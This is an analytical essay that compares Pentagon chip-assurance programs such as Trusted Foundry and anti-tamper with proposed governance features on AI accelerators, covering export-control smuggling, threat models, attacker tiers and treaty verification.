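# What defense chip security teaches about governance features on AI chips

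## What governance features on AI chips are, and what defense chip assurance is

An AI chip, or AI accelerator, is a processor for the vast number of parallel calculations needed to train and run AI models. Many of the chips that governments worry about are graphics processing units (GPUs) from the American company NVIDIA. A governance feature is a function in such a chip, or in its firmware, that lets someone other than the holder verify or limit where the chip is or what it does. The holder is whoever physically has the chip, and the verifier is the party that wants the assurance, such as a regulator, a treaty partner or a military customer.

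Writers also use "hardware-enabled mechanisms" and "on-chip governance" to mean roughly the same thing as "governance features". The Chip Security Act, a bill that Congress was still negotiating in November 2026, uses a broader term, "chip security mechanism". *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) notes that this term also covers periodic audits of the site where the chips are supposed to be.

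Governance features have almost no track record on AI chips, but defense agencies have spent decades trying to make sure they can trust chips made by others and to protect devices that are no longer in their possession.

### Why governments want them

The immediate reason is export control. The United States began restricting exports of NVIDIA's high-end chips to China in August 2022 to keep its technological lead, according to the Associated Press' *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology* (2026). *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives a narrower purpose, to limit adversaries' military and surveillance use of the chips. The rules apply when the chips are sold, and the government knows little about what happens afterwards.

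*Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, explains why this is easy to exploit. Exporters check their buyers against the Entity List, a Commerce Department blacklist. A smuggler can set up a shell company online in hours or days for a few thousand dollars, while investigators may need years to expose it and add it to the list. In one reported case, a smuggler created a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 AI chips from a reseller, installed them in a local data center to fool inspectors, and then shipped them to China.

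Later cases are bigger. In 2026, according to the Associated Press, prosecutors charged three people affiliated with a California company with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of servers to China. American authorities are also investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company and NVIDIA customer, over allegations that it routed large quantities of chips to Chinese firms. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said that the chips Megaspeed bought "did not even enter Singapore". Location data from the chips themselves would be useful evidence when the hardware is in a different country from the paperwork.

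The controls are also blunt because the government doesn't know who has the chips. CNAS notes that Commerce applies them across the board, so they restrict many harmless users. In October 2023 the department asked for ideas on hardware that could limit the training of large models, and suggested that it might exempt chips with such hardware from the restrictions. CNAS favors offering a wider market in return for built-in checks. O'Gara and colleagues are more cautious. They think a government might need extremely high confidence in the checks before rolling back existing controls, and that the checks are more likely to help by making it unnecessary to extend the controls to more countries.

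Location is only part of the problem, because a chip can stay at its approved address while a customer in China uses it over the internet. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department has new rules on remote access to GPU servers, which matter especially for Malaysia and Singapore. To enforce such rules, a verifier has to learn something about who uses the chips and for what.

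The more distant reason is to verify international agreements. If states agreed to limit the size of training runs, or some military uses of AI, each would want evidence that the others were complying. O'Gara and colleagues argue that without this evidence, each state has a reason to race ahead for fear that its rivals are cheating. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) found that such agreements were still at the conceptual or early negotiating stage in April 2026.

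### One chip, from design to data center

NVIDIA designs its Blackwell GPUs and so decides which governance features the silicon can support. It uses design software and some ready-made circuit blocks from other companies. NVIDIA owns no chip factory, so it sends the finished layout to the Taiwanese company TSMC, which prints the circuits onto silicon wafers with lithography machines from the Dutch firm ASML.

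TSMC is a foundry, a company that makes chips designed by other companies. During production it has both the layout and the physical silicon, so a hostile insider could in principle add a hardware trojan, a hidden malicious change to the circuits. NVIDIA could not easily switch to another foundry. As of 2023, according to Ansari, TSMC, Samsung and Intel dominated the production of advanced logic chips.

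Next, TSMC or a contractor packages the chips by cutting the wafer into pieces and mounting them beside stacks of fast memory from another supplier. Technicians then power up the packaged chips and remove the defective ones.

Key provisioning happens around this stage. The chip receives or generates its secret key, and somebody registers it. On the H100, an earlier NVIDIA chip, keys are fused onto the GPU at manufacture, according to a report by the research organization RAND that Ansari summarizes. Whoever runs this step deserves as much scrutiny as the foundry. Unless the chip generates its key internally and never releases it, that party could keep a copy, and anyone with a copy can impersonate the chip.

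A server manufacturer then mounts the GPUs on boards with ordinary processors, power supplies and network links. Distributors and resellers sell the servers to a cloud company or another buyer, who installs them in a data center.

The buyer now holds the chip and has most of the control over it. The holder decides what software runs on the host machine, whether the network cable stays plugged in, and who may enter the building. A determined holder can also take a chip to a laboratory and open it. NVIDIA's remaining control is limited to what it built in beforehand and its ability to issue updates.

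This makes it fairly easy to get a feature into the chips. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), an earlier and longer study, notes that the whole supply chain for the most advanced AI chips lies within a few allied countries, so only they would have to coordinate. It is much harder to keep the feature working once the chips are in somebody else's building.

### Keys, signatures, firmware and seals

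A secret key is a long random number that a device stores and outsiders cannot guess. A car's remote fob contains one, so other fobs of the same model do not open the car.

A digital signature is data that only the owner of a secret key can produce but that anyone can check, using a matching number that the owner makes public. The chip in a modern passport carries the traveler's details and the issuing government's signature, so a reader at the border can detect an altered birth date without contacting that government. In remote attestation, a device such as an AI chip signs a statement about its identity and the software it has loaded, and someone checks that statement from a distance.

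Firmware is the low-level software that comes with a device and runs its hardware, like the code that starts up a home router. The maker can usually change it after the sale, so a firmware update could add some governance features to existing chips. An attacker who loaded altered firmware could remove those features. To prevent this, a chip can check the maker's signature on its firmware before running it.

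The root of trust is the small part of a chip, containing its secret key and the first code it runs, on which the rest of the chip's security depends. When an iPhone starts up, code that Apple permanently built into the chip verifies the next piece of software before running it, that piece verifies the one after, and so on up to the operating system. An attacker who extracts the key from a chip's root of trust can forge any report from that chip.

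This explains the interest in physical protection, which comes in two kinds. A tamper-resistant device makes interference slow, expensive or likely to destroy what is inside. For example, many card-payment terminals erase their cryptographic keys if someone opens the case. A tamper-evident device makes interference leave marks, like the foil under the cap of a medicine bottle, which is easy to tear but can't be put back.

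A tamper-evident chip needs an inspector to check it on site from time to time. Choosing between tamper resistance and tamper evidence is therefore largely a choice between paying engineers once and paying inspectors for as long as the chip runs. CNAS proposed starting with tamper evidence and hardening later generations of chips until inspections became less necessary. Ansari considers tamper evidence the right standard, not just a first step, on the model of the International Atomic Energy Agency's nuclear verification.

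### Location verification, usage reporting and usage limits

Proposed governance features fall into three groups. The first, location verification, checks where a chip is, usually by timing its signed reply to a server at a known location. The result can be approximate, which advocates consider an advantage. CNAS describes a check that could confirm that a chip is not in China without revealing its exact location or anything about its work.

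Usage reporting gives the verifier facts about the work itself, such as how many operations a training run took or how many chips it used. The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on general-purpose models whose training took more than 10²⁵ operations. But Ansari found that the EU, the United States and Britain all lacked an independent technical way to check the figures developers report. A signed count from the chips could provide one, ideally without exposing the developer's code, data or model.

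Usage limits restrict what a chip may do, or for how long, without fresh authorization. Under offline licensing, the chip uses up a license as it computes, then slows down or stops when the license runs out. A RAND version that Ansari describes would cut an unlicensed chip to 1% of its performance. If an outsider can disable the chip by withholding the license, the usage limit is also a kill switch. Other designs cap the number of chips that can exchange data at high speed, so that the holder cannot assemble a cluster big enough to train a leading model.

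Parts of the first two families are already in commercial service. NVIDIA offers data-center customers a free monitoring service, Fleet Intelligence. The customer installs a small program on its servers, and the program streams data on power use, temperature, workload and faults to NVIDIA's cloud. On newer chips, it also collects measurements of the GPU's configuration, which the chip signs with certificates that derive from NVIDIA's root of trust. An NVIDIA server compares the measurements with reference values and returns a pass or a fail. The program only reads data, so it is not a usage limit.

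NVIDIA designed the service for customers who want to monitor their own machines, and it was opt-in when first announced, as PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs* noted. On November 30, 2026, during the Megaspeed affair, NVIDIA said it would require neoclouds outside the United States (cloud companies that specialize in renting out AI chips) to use the tool, so that they can verify the identity and location of their chips for Commerce Department audits.

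The service then covered over 100,000 GPUs. A leading developer might use that many to train a single frontier system, according to O'Gara and colleagues. The Associated Press reports that Commerce has approved the sale of about 880,000 less advanced American chips to Chinese buyers. These include NVIDIA's H200, which belongs to the older Hopper generation, for which Fleet Intelligence provides monitoring but no attestation.

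Usage limits on AI chips are still proposals, although Intel has sold processors with extra functions that customers pay to unlock. Ansari rated 20 hardware mechanisms on a scale from deployable to speculative, and classed software-based location checks as near-term. By the same rating, trustworthy on-chip counting of operations and built-in off-switches need research and development, and chip-level caps on networking are speculative.

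CNAS sounds more optimistic, and says that much of the required functionality is already widely deployed. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because CNAS concedes that commercial versions are not typically built to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access, such as a smuggler with state backing. CNAS estimates that closing this gap would take 18 months to four years, and Ansari cites a further four years for the new chips to spread widely enough. The total is five and a half to eight years from the start of serious work.

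### What defense chip assurance covers

Defense chip assurance is a loose name for how defense agencies gain confidence that a chip or device does what it should and will not compromise their security after it leaves their control.

In the Trusted Foundry program, the Pentagon paid for access to vetted domestic factories so that it could rely on the chips in its weapons. This approach is hard to apply to AI chips made in Taiwan. The Pentagon's anti-tamper program aims to deter or delay anyone who tries to learn how an exported or captured weapon works by taking it apart. Government computers use remote attestation to show a central server what software they have started. Custodians of American encryption equipment track each controlled cryptographic item individually, because these devices are sensitive even though they are unclassified. Under end-use monitoring, officials visit foreign buyers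 to check that exported weapons are still with the approved user and used for the approved purpose.

Some military radios and navigation receivers lose their protected functions unless somebody loads a current key, so they are the closest working equivalent of a usage limit. Over the years, people have also alleged that some military and commercial chips contain kill switches or backdoors. A backdoor is a hidden means of access that the holder does not know about or control. Foreign governments that buy American fighter aircraft have worried that Washington could disable the planes remotely, and buyers of AI chips might have a similar worry about a license check.

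Some of these lessons may not transfer to AI chips, because companies sell AI chips commercially by the hundred thousand, sometimes to buyers with strong reasons to defeat the check.

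## Who the adversary is in each case

An air force that buys a processor for its own fighter wants the chip to work, and worries that someone may have tampered with it during design or manufacturing. With a governance feature on an AI chip, the adversary may be the chip's owner. Such an owner gains by defeating the feature, can keep the chip in its own building for as long as it likes, and has nobody there to stop it from opening one. The chip's maker is usually on the verifier's side.

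Security engineers call this a difference in threat model, meaning who the adversary is, what access and resources they have, and what counts as failure. The National Security Agency's *DoD Microelectronics* (2022), guidance for programs that use custom chips, sets out the military's threat model for its own chips. The goal is confidence that a chip has no unexpected behavior that an adversary planted or could exploit. The attacker gets in through a vendor, a computer network, a design center, a factory or a shipment. The agency's more recent work has the same focus. In August 2026 it published a catalog of threats to custom chips in 18 categories, including design software and circuit blocks from outside suppliers, according to IC News' *NSA releases guidance to address threats in ASIC development*.

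Commercial chip security has also mostly protected users from outsiders. Governance features need a different threat model, O'Gara and colleagues write, "in which the users themselves could be attackers". Existing commercial features therefore fall short against a holder with physical access. For example, NVIDIA designed the H100's protections for cloud customers who share hardware, according to the RAND report that Ansari cites. The attacker need not be an enemy state. CNAS uses "adversary" for anyone who tries to get around a governance mechanism, including a company that just wants to avoid a regulation.

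### One chip in four situations

The table compares a processor in an American fighter, a processor in an American missile sold abroad, an AI chip exported under license, and an AI chip covered by a treaty between rivals. The unit counts are order-of-magnitude estimates.

| | US fighter | US missile sold abroad | AI chip exported under license | AI chip under a treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier | US military | US government | US Commerce Department | The rival state, or a joint inspectorate |
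| Adversary | A foreign state working through a supplier or an insider | The buyer's engineers, or a third state that obtains a missile | The buyer, a smuggler, or a state behind them | The state that holds the chips, possibly helped by its own chip industry |
| Who has possession | US military | The buyer's armed forces | A data center company abroad | Each state and its companies |
| Who holds the keys | US military | US government decides, under a key management plan | The chip contains its own key; the designer controls the key that signs firmware | Unsettled; some proposals require several states to approve together |
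| Number of units | Hundreds to a few thousand | Dozens to thousands per sale | Hundreds of thousands | Possibly millions |
| What failure means | The processor stops or misbehaves when an enemy chooses | One missile reveals how the whole type works | Thousands of chips work for a banned user | A state secretly breaks the limits, or the feature exposes or disables a state's own computers |

NSA would have the fighter program first rate the whole aircraft by the harm its failure would cause, then lower the rating of less critical parts. It warns against lowering ratings too quickly. A simple component that distributes power may handle nothing secret, but sabotaging it could be catastrophic. The military can act on such warnings before the plane flies because it has the parts and can test them or buy others.

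The verifier's best opportunity to act on an exported AI chip is before the sale. After that, the verifier depends on the chip's reports and whatever access the holder allows.

### Why anti-tamper is the closer precedent

The exported AI chip is much more like the missile than the fighter. The United States hands both the chip and the missile to somebody it does not fully trust, and each has to protect itself from then on. The Department of Defense's policy directive, *Anti-Tamper (AT)* (2015), explicitly covers foreign military sales and other exports. Under the directive, anti-tamper should make a system harder to alter as well as harder to study. A governance feature mainly needs protection from alteration.

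Supply assurance, the purpose of the Trusted Foundry program, is a less direct precedent because it does nothing to stop a dishonest holder of the chip. It still matters, since a saboteur at the foundry could ruin a governance feature before the chip reached a customer.

Even the missile is an imperfect comparison, because the buyer can use it fully without touching its protections. DSCA's *Foreign Military Sales*, guidance from the Pentagon agency that manages arms sales, includes a standard contract note telling buyers that the government may build in anti-tamper protection, and that this will not affect operations if they follow the technical documentation. A buyer who breaks the protection learns some secrets but does not get a better missile, whereas a banned user who breaks the usage limit on an AI chip gets a working chip.

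An attacker may need to open only one missile to learn how the type works, but needs thousands of chips to train a leading AI model. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025), which proposes spreading license checks across thousands of small circuits on each chip, therefore defines its main security goal as preventing the unauthorized use of 10,000 chips or more, so a few cracked chips would not count as failure.

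Some simple arithmetic shows what this requires. Suppose an attack costs *F* dollars to develop and *c* dollars to apply to each chip, and an unlocked chip is worth *v* dollars to the attacker. Unlocking *N* chips is worthwhile if

*F*/*N* + *c* < *v*.

For the middle of its three assurance levels, NSA considers attacks that take up to 50 work-years. At a generous $500,000 per work-year, *F* would be $25 million. Spread over 10,000 AI chips, that is $2,500 per chip, and these chips can sell for tens of thousands of dollars. A development cost that might seem too high for one target is therefore affordable here, so the protection has to come mostly from *c*. An attack that requires weeks in a laboratory for every chip is impractical at scale, but *c* falls to nearly zero if the attacker finds a firmware flaw or a secret that all the chips share.

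Limits on cluster size are an exception, because an attacker might need to crack only a few of the chips. O'Gara and colleagues note that a few compromised chips might serve as a bridge between clusters that are supposed to be separate, passing along enough training data to combine them into one large training run.

The AI verifier has one advantage in that AI chips go out of date quickly, while a missile can be worth studying for decades. O'Gara and colleagues assume that a chip has a working life of around three years, and suggest that fixing known flaws in each generation would force attackers to start again.

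### A treaty between rivals

If the United States and China agreed to limit large training runs, the United States would worry about the holder of American chips in Chinese data centers, as it does under export controls. China would worry about the maker of those chips, as the Pentagon does with its fighter, because NVIDIA might have hidden a backdoor in the governance feature. For chips that Huawei designed and a Chinese foundry made, the United States would have no friendly party in the chain. China would have the same problem with NVIDIA chips in American data centers.

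So under a treaty, each side faces both defense problems. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes what can go wrong when the verifier does not trust the designer. The designer might keep copies of the secret keys, or sign a firmware update that switches the feature off. It might also misstate the chip's performance, which would distort any estimate of how much computation a training run used. Checking that the finished chip matches its published design is not enough, because the design could itself contain a backdoor.

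One response is for the two sides to build a data center they both trust and rerun samples of each other's work there. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that this moves the problem to the chips in that building. The parties would need confidence that NVIDIA, TSMC, the memory supplier Micron and many others had added no vulnerabilities, and it is unclear what would give them that confidence. Open-source processors offer some precedent, but they are far slower than AI chips.

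Nuclear inspectors have struggled with a much smaller version of this problem. An inspector wants to measure a warhead's radiation to confirm that it is genuine, but the owner does not want the readings to reveal its design. Engineers have tried to build instruments that measure the radiation but display only a yes or a no. This works only if the owner believes the instrument leaks nothing and the inspector believes the owner did not rig it. *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (Kütt and Glaser, 2019) reports that almost thirty years of work had produced no widely accepted system. Kütt and Glaser built a prototype around the 6502, a processor with about 4,200 transistors, whose designers could not have foreseen such a use and so had no reason to plant a backdoor for it. *A physical unclonable neutron sensor for nuclear arms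 control inspections* (Philippe and d'Errico, 2020) describes a sensor that does not rely on trusted electronics at all.

Neither approach would work for AI chips, which have to be new and fast. An H100 has 80 billion transistors, about 19 million times as many as the 6502. The realistic option is to keep the trusted part small. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes placing a separate open-source processor beside the AI chip to check everything that goes in and out. All the parties would monitor the supply chain for this processor and its enclosure, and a quorum of states could control its rules. This would leave much less hardware to inspect, though each side would still have to confirm that the finished processors matched the published design.

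### How strong an attacker to plan for

Ansari divides attackers into three tiers. Commercial firms that want to avoid fees or reporting would mostly attack the software, for instance by modifying firmware or disguising their workloads. Existing techniques can in principle defend against these attacks. Well-resourced non-state groups might also attack the hardware, by measuring a chip's power use to infer its keys or by disturbing its voltage as it checks a license. States have laboratories that can open a chip, probe its wiring and edit its circuits with an ion beam.

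Ansari does not think states could do this to thousands of chips. He considers supply chain sabotage the more serious threat from states, because one change at the design or manufacturing stage would affect a whole production run. China would have to infiltrate NVIDIA, TSMC or a supplier to make such a change under export controls, but could order domestic companies to make it under a treaty that covered Chinese chips.

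Petrie plans mainly for a secret non-state project with a billion dollars, and treats a state that openly tries to unlock its chips as a more ambitious case. NSA's defense guidance instead measures all costs relative to a nation-state, even at its lowest level, which covers attacks that take about six person-years or less. The highest level covers attacks that a state makes a national priority. How much protection a program needs depends on how much damage a successful attack would do. The same approach would suit AI chips, since a false location report from a small research cluster matters much less than a secret training run that breaks a treaty.

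Writers disagree about how much security is enough. Ansari's preference for tamper evidence on the nuclear model follows from the tiers. Companies and non-state groups should lose more by cheating than by complying, and a state that attacks its own chips should leave evidence for inspectors to find. O'Gara and colleagues want protection against well-resourced attackers, "potentially up to and including state-level actors". Petrie and colleagues set the strictest standard, a tamper-proof enclosure that could resist even highly motivated states, although they concede that early versions may have to be less secure.

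These positions differ partly in whether the attacker minds being caught. CNAS distinguishes three contexts on this basis, and O'Gara and colleagues adopt them. In a minimally adversarial context, attackers spend little and are very anxious to avoid discovery. In a covertly adversarial context, they spend heavily but still want to stay hidden. In an openly adversarial context, they do not mind being discovered.

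Tamper evidence can work in the first two contexts if an inspector gets to see the chip. So Ansari's standard is reasonable for a treaty with inspections, as long as the parties want to remain in it. It would not restrain a state that had decided to leave. When North Korea removed the International Atomic Energy Agency's seals at its Yongbyon nuclear complex in December 2002 and expelled the inspectors, the agency knew about the tampering but could not stop it.

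Ansari's standard is weakest against smuggling, the problem governments have today. Once a chip has disappeared into an undeclared data center, no inspector will see its seal. Tamper evidence could still deter an approved buyer who expects inspections, but only resistance built into the chip can help against a smuggler, and a state-backed smuggler has access to a state's laboratories. A single standard for all AI chips would therefore be a mistake. Export licensing for risky destinations needs the stronger standard, tamper resistance, even though the diplomatic stakes are lower than in a treaty.

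Stronger protection also has drawbacks. O'Gara and colleagues warn that a sealed enclosure could hinder repairs, and that even rare false alarms would disrupt training on thousands of chips.

### Insiders and diverted equipment

The contrast between the two fields can be exaggerated, because the military also guards against people on its own side. NSA counts any single uncleared American with access to the supply chain as an easy way in, and a single cleared American as a difficult one. Its highest level assumes that several people in different parts of the chain may be working for the adversary. Adversaries also get hold of equipment. AcqNotes' *Anti-Tamper*, a reference page on defense procurement, says that the protections also apply to systems "no longer within U.S. control".

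Defense equipment is sometimes lost to an adversary, which supports the comparison with anti-tamper. Whoever holds a captured missile or a smuggled AI chip wants to defeat its protection, and supply assurance does little to prevent that in either case.

A disloyal insider works against the organization that holds the chip, and that organization can vet staff, restrict access and investigate. NSA notes that redundancy can serve the same purpose as a security clearance by ensuring that no single person can cause harm. These measures don't work if the employer is the attacker. For example, having two engineers check each other's work gives Commerce no assurance if their company has told both of them to break the license check.

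The AI side is also less clear-cut than the basic contrast suggests. Many holders would welcome better security, above all to protect their model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) proposes a tamper-resistant module to store the weights and run the model. A company might willingly buy such hardware to prevent theft, and a verifier could build on it. But the company could still attack any parts that served only the verifier.

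The chip maker cannot be completely trusted either. Export controls cost chip companies a lot of revenue, and CNAS would offer them a wider market. That gives them good reason to build a feature that satisfies the regulator, but less reason to find out whether a determined customer could break it. CNAS also recommends independent attack testing and public prizes for anyone who finds a flaw.

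## The Pentagon's Trusted Foundry program

The Trusted Foundry program is the Pentagon's main attempt to establish trust in a chip by vetting the company that makes it. Officials check a factory's staff, security and record-keeping, and rely on those checks when they accept its chips. Since 2004 this has given the military assurance about a small number of custom chips. It has also left the military dependent on one supplier for the most advanced of them. No accredited factory can make a current AI chip.

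### The IBM contract

In the early 2000s, chip companies were planning most of their new advanced factories outside the United States. In 2003 Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy secretary of defense, called for a strategy to secure trusted chips for weapons, intelligence and communications, according to *A Recent History of US Semiconductor Policy, 1980-2025* (Blessing, 2025). The strategy appeared that October. Under guidance dated January 27, 2004, the military's most vital systems were to use only trusted foundry services for their custom chips, according to *Trusted IC Supplier Accreditation Program* (2011), a page from DAU, the Pentagon's procurement school.

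In *Integrated Circuits Supply Chain Issues in a Global Commercial Market*, Cohen (2007) explained to Congress why the obvious alternative, a government factory, made no economic sense. As a rule of thumb, a chip factory needs annual revenue of three times its construction cost, so a $5 billion plant would need $15 billion a year. Cohen's institute estimated that the Pentagon and its contractors spent only $3 billion to $5 billion a year on chips of all kinds.

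NSA had meanwhile found a cheaper arrangement with IBM, the only company in the country that could meet the government's needs for advanced trusted chips. The Pentagon joined, and the contract began in fiscal year 2004. Under its take-or-pay terms, the government paid in advance for a set amount of production each year and lost whatever it did not use. IBM also promised two years' notice before retiring a manufacturing process, so programs could place a last order, according to an NSA presentation in the Defense Science Board's *High Performance Microchip Supply*.

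Much of the cost of a production run is fixed, so an NSA office combined designs from several programs on the same silicon wafer. In fiscal 2006 it put together 13 shared wafers, averaging 15 designs each. Cohen reports that the office estimated its savings at more than $160 million compared with spot prices.

### What accreditation certifies

IBM offered only advanced processes, and many weapons use older ones. The Pentagon therefore began accrediting other companies in 2006. The Defense Microelectronics Activity (DMEA), a Pentagon agency, now runs the whole program.

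A custom radar chip may pass through several companies. One designs it, another makes the masks (the stencils that carry the circuit pattern), a foundry prints the circuits onto wafers, and others package and test the chips. DMEA accredits suppliers for each of these services, because a trusted foundry offers little protection if the wafers then go to an unvetted packaging plant.

A company that wants accreditation first needs security clearances for its site and for the people who handle the work. The IBM contract provided for clearances up to Secret, the middle of the three main American levels. A more automated plant needs fewer cleared people.

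The company must control what happens inside the building, too. *Building Mission Assurance with Trusted Suppliers* (Chesebrough, 2024) lists process controls, internal and external audits, and systems for managing quality and configuration. Configuration management means tracking the approved version of a design so that nobody can quietly substitute another. The company must also protect the design files, since a thief could learn from them how a weapon works.

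The supplier also maintains a chain of custody, documenting how it acquires, transfers, handles and disposes of materials and components. Chesebrough adds that it logs people and materials and keeps the work in somebody's line of sight. If a tray of chips disappeared for an hour, the records should show it.

Finally, DMEA inspects the company's ability to do all this. According to testimony in the House Armed Services Committee's *Assessing DOD's Assured Access to Microelectronics in Support of U.S. National Security* (2015), 72 suppliers then had accreditation, and 22 of them were foundries. Suppliers can use accreditation as a seal of approval when they bid for work, but it does not guarantee them any orders.

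### What it does not certify

None of these steps shows that a finished chip contains only what its designers intended. DMEA's *Trusted Supplier Program* defines trust as confidence that comes from "assessing the integrity of the people and processes" behind a component. A restaurant's hygiene certificate is similar, since the inspector checks the kitchen without testing every meal.

At the 2015 hearing, a congressman asked whether Pentagon staff were at the foundries checking the chips. Kristen Baldwin, a senior Pentagon engineering official, answered by describing the accreditation process. The Pentagon has laboratories that examine chips, but they can handle only a limited number. Brett Hamilton, a Navy engineer who worked on this problem, told the House Armed Services Committee that "we can't really test our way out of this problem". A saboteur might need to add only 1,000 transistors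 to a chip, and the largest commercial chip at the time had 20 billion.

Vetting the maker therefore partly substitutes for a test that nobody can run at scale. It makes tampering harder and more likely to leave a trail. But a cleared employee could still betray the company, and an accredited foundry would still manufacture a hardware trojan already in the design files. Accrediting the design company reduces the risk of such a trojan but doesn't remove it, especially if the designers bought some circuit blocks from elsewhere.

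### IBM sells its factories

By 2014 IBM wanted to leave the chip-making business, where it was losing about $750 million a year, according to Andre Gudger, then the Pentagon's acting head of industrial policy. In October it announced that it would transfer its factories to GlobalFoundries, and the deal closed in July 2015. GlobalFoundries was based in the United States but owned by Mubadala, an investment company owned by the Abu Dhabi government.

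The Pentagon's contract gave it little protection. IBM had signed a second ten-year agreement in 2014, but it was a one-year contract with options to renew. Baldwin told the subcommittee that IBM was the only bidder and that these were the terms it would accept.

In *Trusted Defense Microelectronics*, testimony from Congress's audit office, Mak (2015) identified the underlying mistake in the Pentagon's strategy, which dealt with the risks of malicious circuits getting into its chips and secrets getting out, but not the risk of relying on one company. Although 63 other suppliers were accredited in August 2014, none had IBM's advanced processes, and Mak found no near-term replacement.

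A survey found 139 government programs that used the former IBM plants, and 120 of them required trusted service. Pentagon officials estimated the cost of losing access to the plants at hundreds of millions of dollars in one answer to Congress and at more than a billion in another.

The supply of chips continued. The government transferred the contract to a new American subsidiary of GlobalFoundries under a special security agreement. Many of the same people kept making the same products at the same two plants, in East Fishkill, New York, and Burlington, Vermont. An IBM unit continued to oversee security, and DMEA gave the plants interim accreditation under their new owner.

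DMEA may have been right to keep the accreditation in place, but it could hardly have refused, because withdrawing it would have left 120 programs without a trusted source. An inspector with no alternative supplier has a strong reason to find the existing one acceptable, and a verifier who depended on TSMC would have the same reason.

The Pentagon remained in a weak position after the sale. The Potomac Institute for Policy Studies' *Trusted State-of-the-Art Foundry Access* (2018) estimated that the contract brought in less than 2% of GlobalFoundries' revenue and noted that either side could end it each year. In 2018 GlobalFoundries stopped pursuing processes more advanced than 12 nanometers for its own commercial reasons. The following year it agreed to sell the East Fishkill plant to another American chip maker, ON Semiconductor.

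Even so, the Pentagon awarded a third ten-year contract, which GlobalFoundries (2023) announced in September 2023. The Pentagon can spend up to $3.1 billion under the contract, but the company is not guaranteed that amount. The first award was for $17.3 million.

That contract was in its fourth year in late 2026. Military programs must still get custom chips from accredited suppliers, and since February 2024 exceptions have required approval from the head of their service or agency. A 2025 instruction also tells programs to base their decisions on evidence about the chips. This should help when no trusted supplier is available.

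### How far the program reaches

The Pentagon does not seem to publish the share of its chips that comes from trusted suppliers, but Cohen's figures allow a rough estimate. The program did a little over $100 million of business in fiscal 2006, or about 2% to 3% of the $3 billion to $5 billion that the military and its contractors spent on chips. This estimate leaves out direct sales by the other accredited companies, but there were only a handful then. In 2015 the Pentagon put its annual spending on trusted services at about $65 million, so the share probably had not risen much.

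Most of the rest were catalog products, such as ordinary processors and memory, which the accreditation rule does not cover. The Pentagon uses enough foreign-made chips that they need separate treatment.

The military is also a minor customer for the chip industry. Gudger told Congress in 2015 that it accounted for less than 1% of the market. In the 1960s and 1970s it was a major buyer and could steer the technology. Now, according to the National Academies' *Strategies to Enable Assured Access to Semiconductors for the Department of Defense* (2024), leading chip companies do not seek its business and sometimes avoid it.

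The gap in technology matters most for AI chips. Engineers label manufacturing processes in nanometers. The number no longer measures any particular part of the chip, but a smaller number indicates a newer process that fits more transistors into the same area.

When the program began, IBM's trusted processes, at 90 to 130 nanometers, were near the leading edge. Merritt (2017) reported in *U.S. Paves Roads to Trusted Fabs* that by July 2017 the program's one advanced source offered no process smaller than 32 nanometers. The National Academies give the limit at around that time as 90 nanometers, an even older process. NVIDIA launched a data-center GPU on TSMC's 12-nanometer process in 2017.

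Accredited suppliers have since reached 12 nanometers. GlobalFoundries' plant in Malta, New York, received the highest level of accreditation in 2023, and ORF America's *The U.S. Defense Industry Still Faces a Chip Challenge* describes it as the most advanced trusted foundry producing chips at scale for the military. But TSMC makes NVIDIA's Blackwell chips on a 4-nanometer-class process and their successors on a 3-nanometer one. The most advanced accredited process is therefore roughly comparable to the one used for NVIDIA's leading chips nine years ago.

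It is unlikely to catch up soon. In October 2026 GlobalFoundries agreed to expand its investment in Malta and Burlington to $5 billion, but Semiconductor Today's *GlobalFoundries’ CHIPS Program award amended to support $5bn investment* reports that the money is for other specialties, such as chips that communicate with light. The Pentagon has turned to Intel for more advanced processes, giving it a separate $3 billion award in 2024.

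Even with better access to factories, few military programs could recover the cost of designing a custom chip for an advanced process. Hamilton cited an estimate of more than $300 million to design one for a 10-nanometer process, which a company can recover if it sells millions of chips.

### The case for the program, and what carries over

Defenders of the program say it should not be judged by chips it was never supposed to cover. The Pentagon created it for custom chips, and Cohen argued that it had "notable success" with them. These chips deserve special attention because they may contain secret algorithms, and a weapon may depend on them to work. They are also easier to sabotage selectively, since a custom radar chip has only a few users, all of them worth attacking. Millions of civilians use the same memory chips as the military, so an attacker cannot easily aim a change at the military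 alone, and many people could notice a fault.

This is a good defense of the program's scope, but the evidence that the program achieved its purpose is more mixed. Cohen worked for an institute that had helped shape the program, and the results he gave Congress were mostly about access and price. The Pentagon got advanced chips in small quantities, at prices it said were comparable to what a commercial customer would pay for a similar volume. It is much harder to say how much sabotage the program prevented, because there is no record of attacks that were never attempted. Still, the program clearly closed off some easy opportunities for attackers, and the supply of chips continued after a change of owner.

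Some of this could carry over to AI chips, but only for small parts of the problem. Key provisioning, the step that gives a chip its secret key, involves far fewer people and machines than making the whole chip, so cleared staff, controlled rooms and a chain of custody would suit it well. An accredited plant might also make the separate security processor that Petrie and colleagues want to place beside each AI chip, because it would only check traffic and licenses and so may not need the newest manufacturing process.

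The assurance would not cover steps outside the accredited chain, such as work at a packaging plant in Taiwan that joined the security processor to the AI chip. It would also depend on who needed it. The Commerce Department could reasonably rely on American security clearances, but if China were a treaty partner, the Pentagon's vetting of the workforce would make it more suspicious.

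## AI chips made by foreign foundries

No Pentagon-accredited plant can make a leading AI chip, so any governance feature on such a chip has to be built in factories that the Pentagon has not vetted. An American regulator can still trust a feature on a chip designed in the United States and made in Taiwan, because TSMC would risk its whole business by sabotaging the feature and NVIDIA can compare finished chips with its own design. A rival government has much less reason to trust the feature, because it would also suspect NVIDIA.

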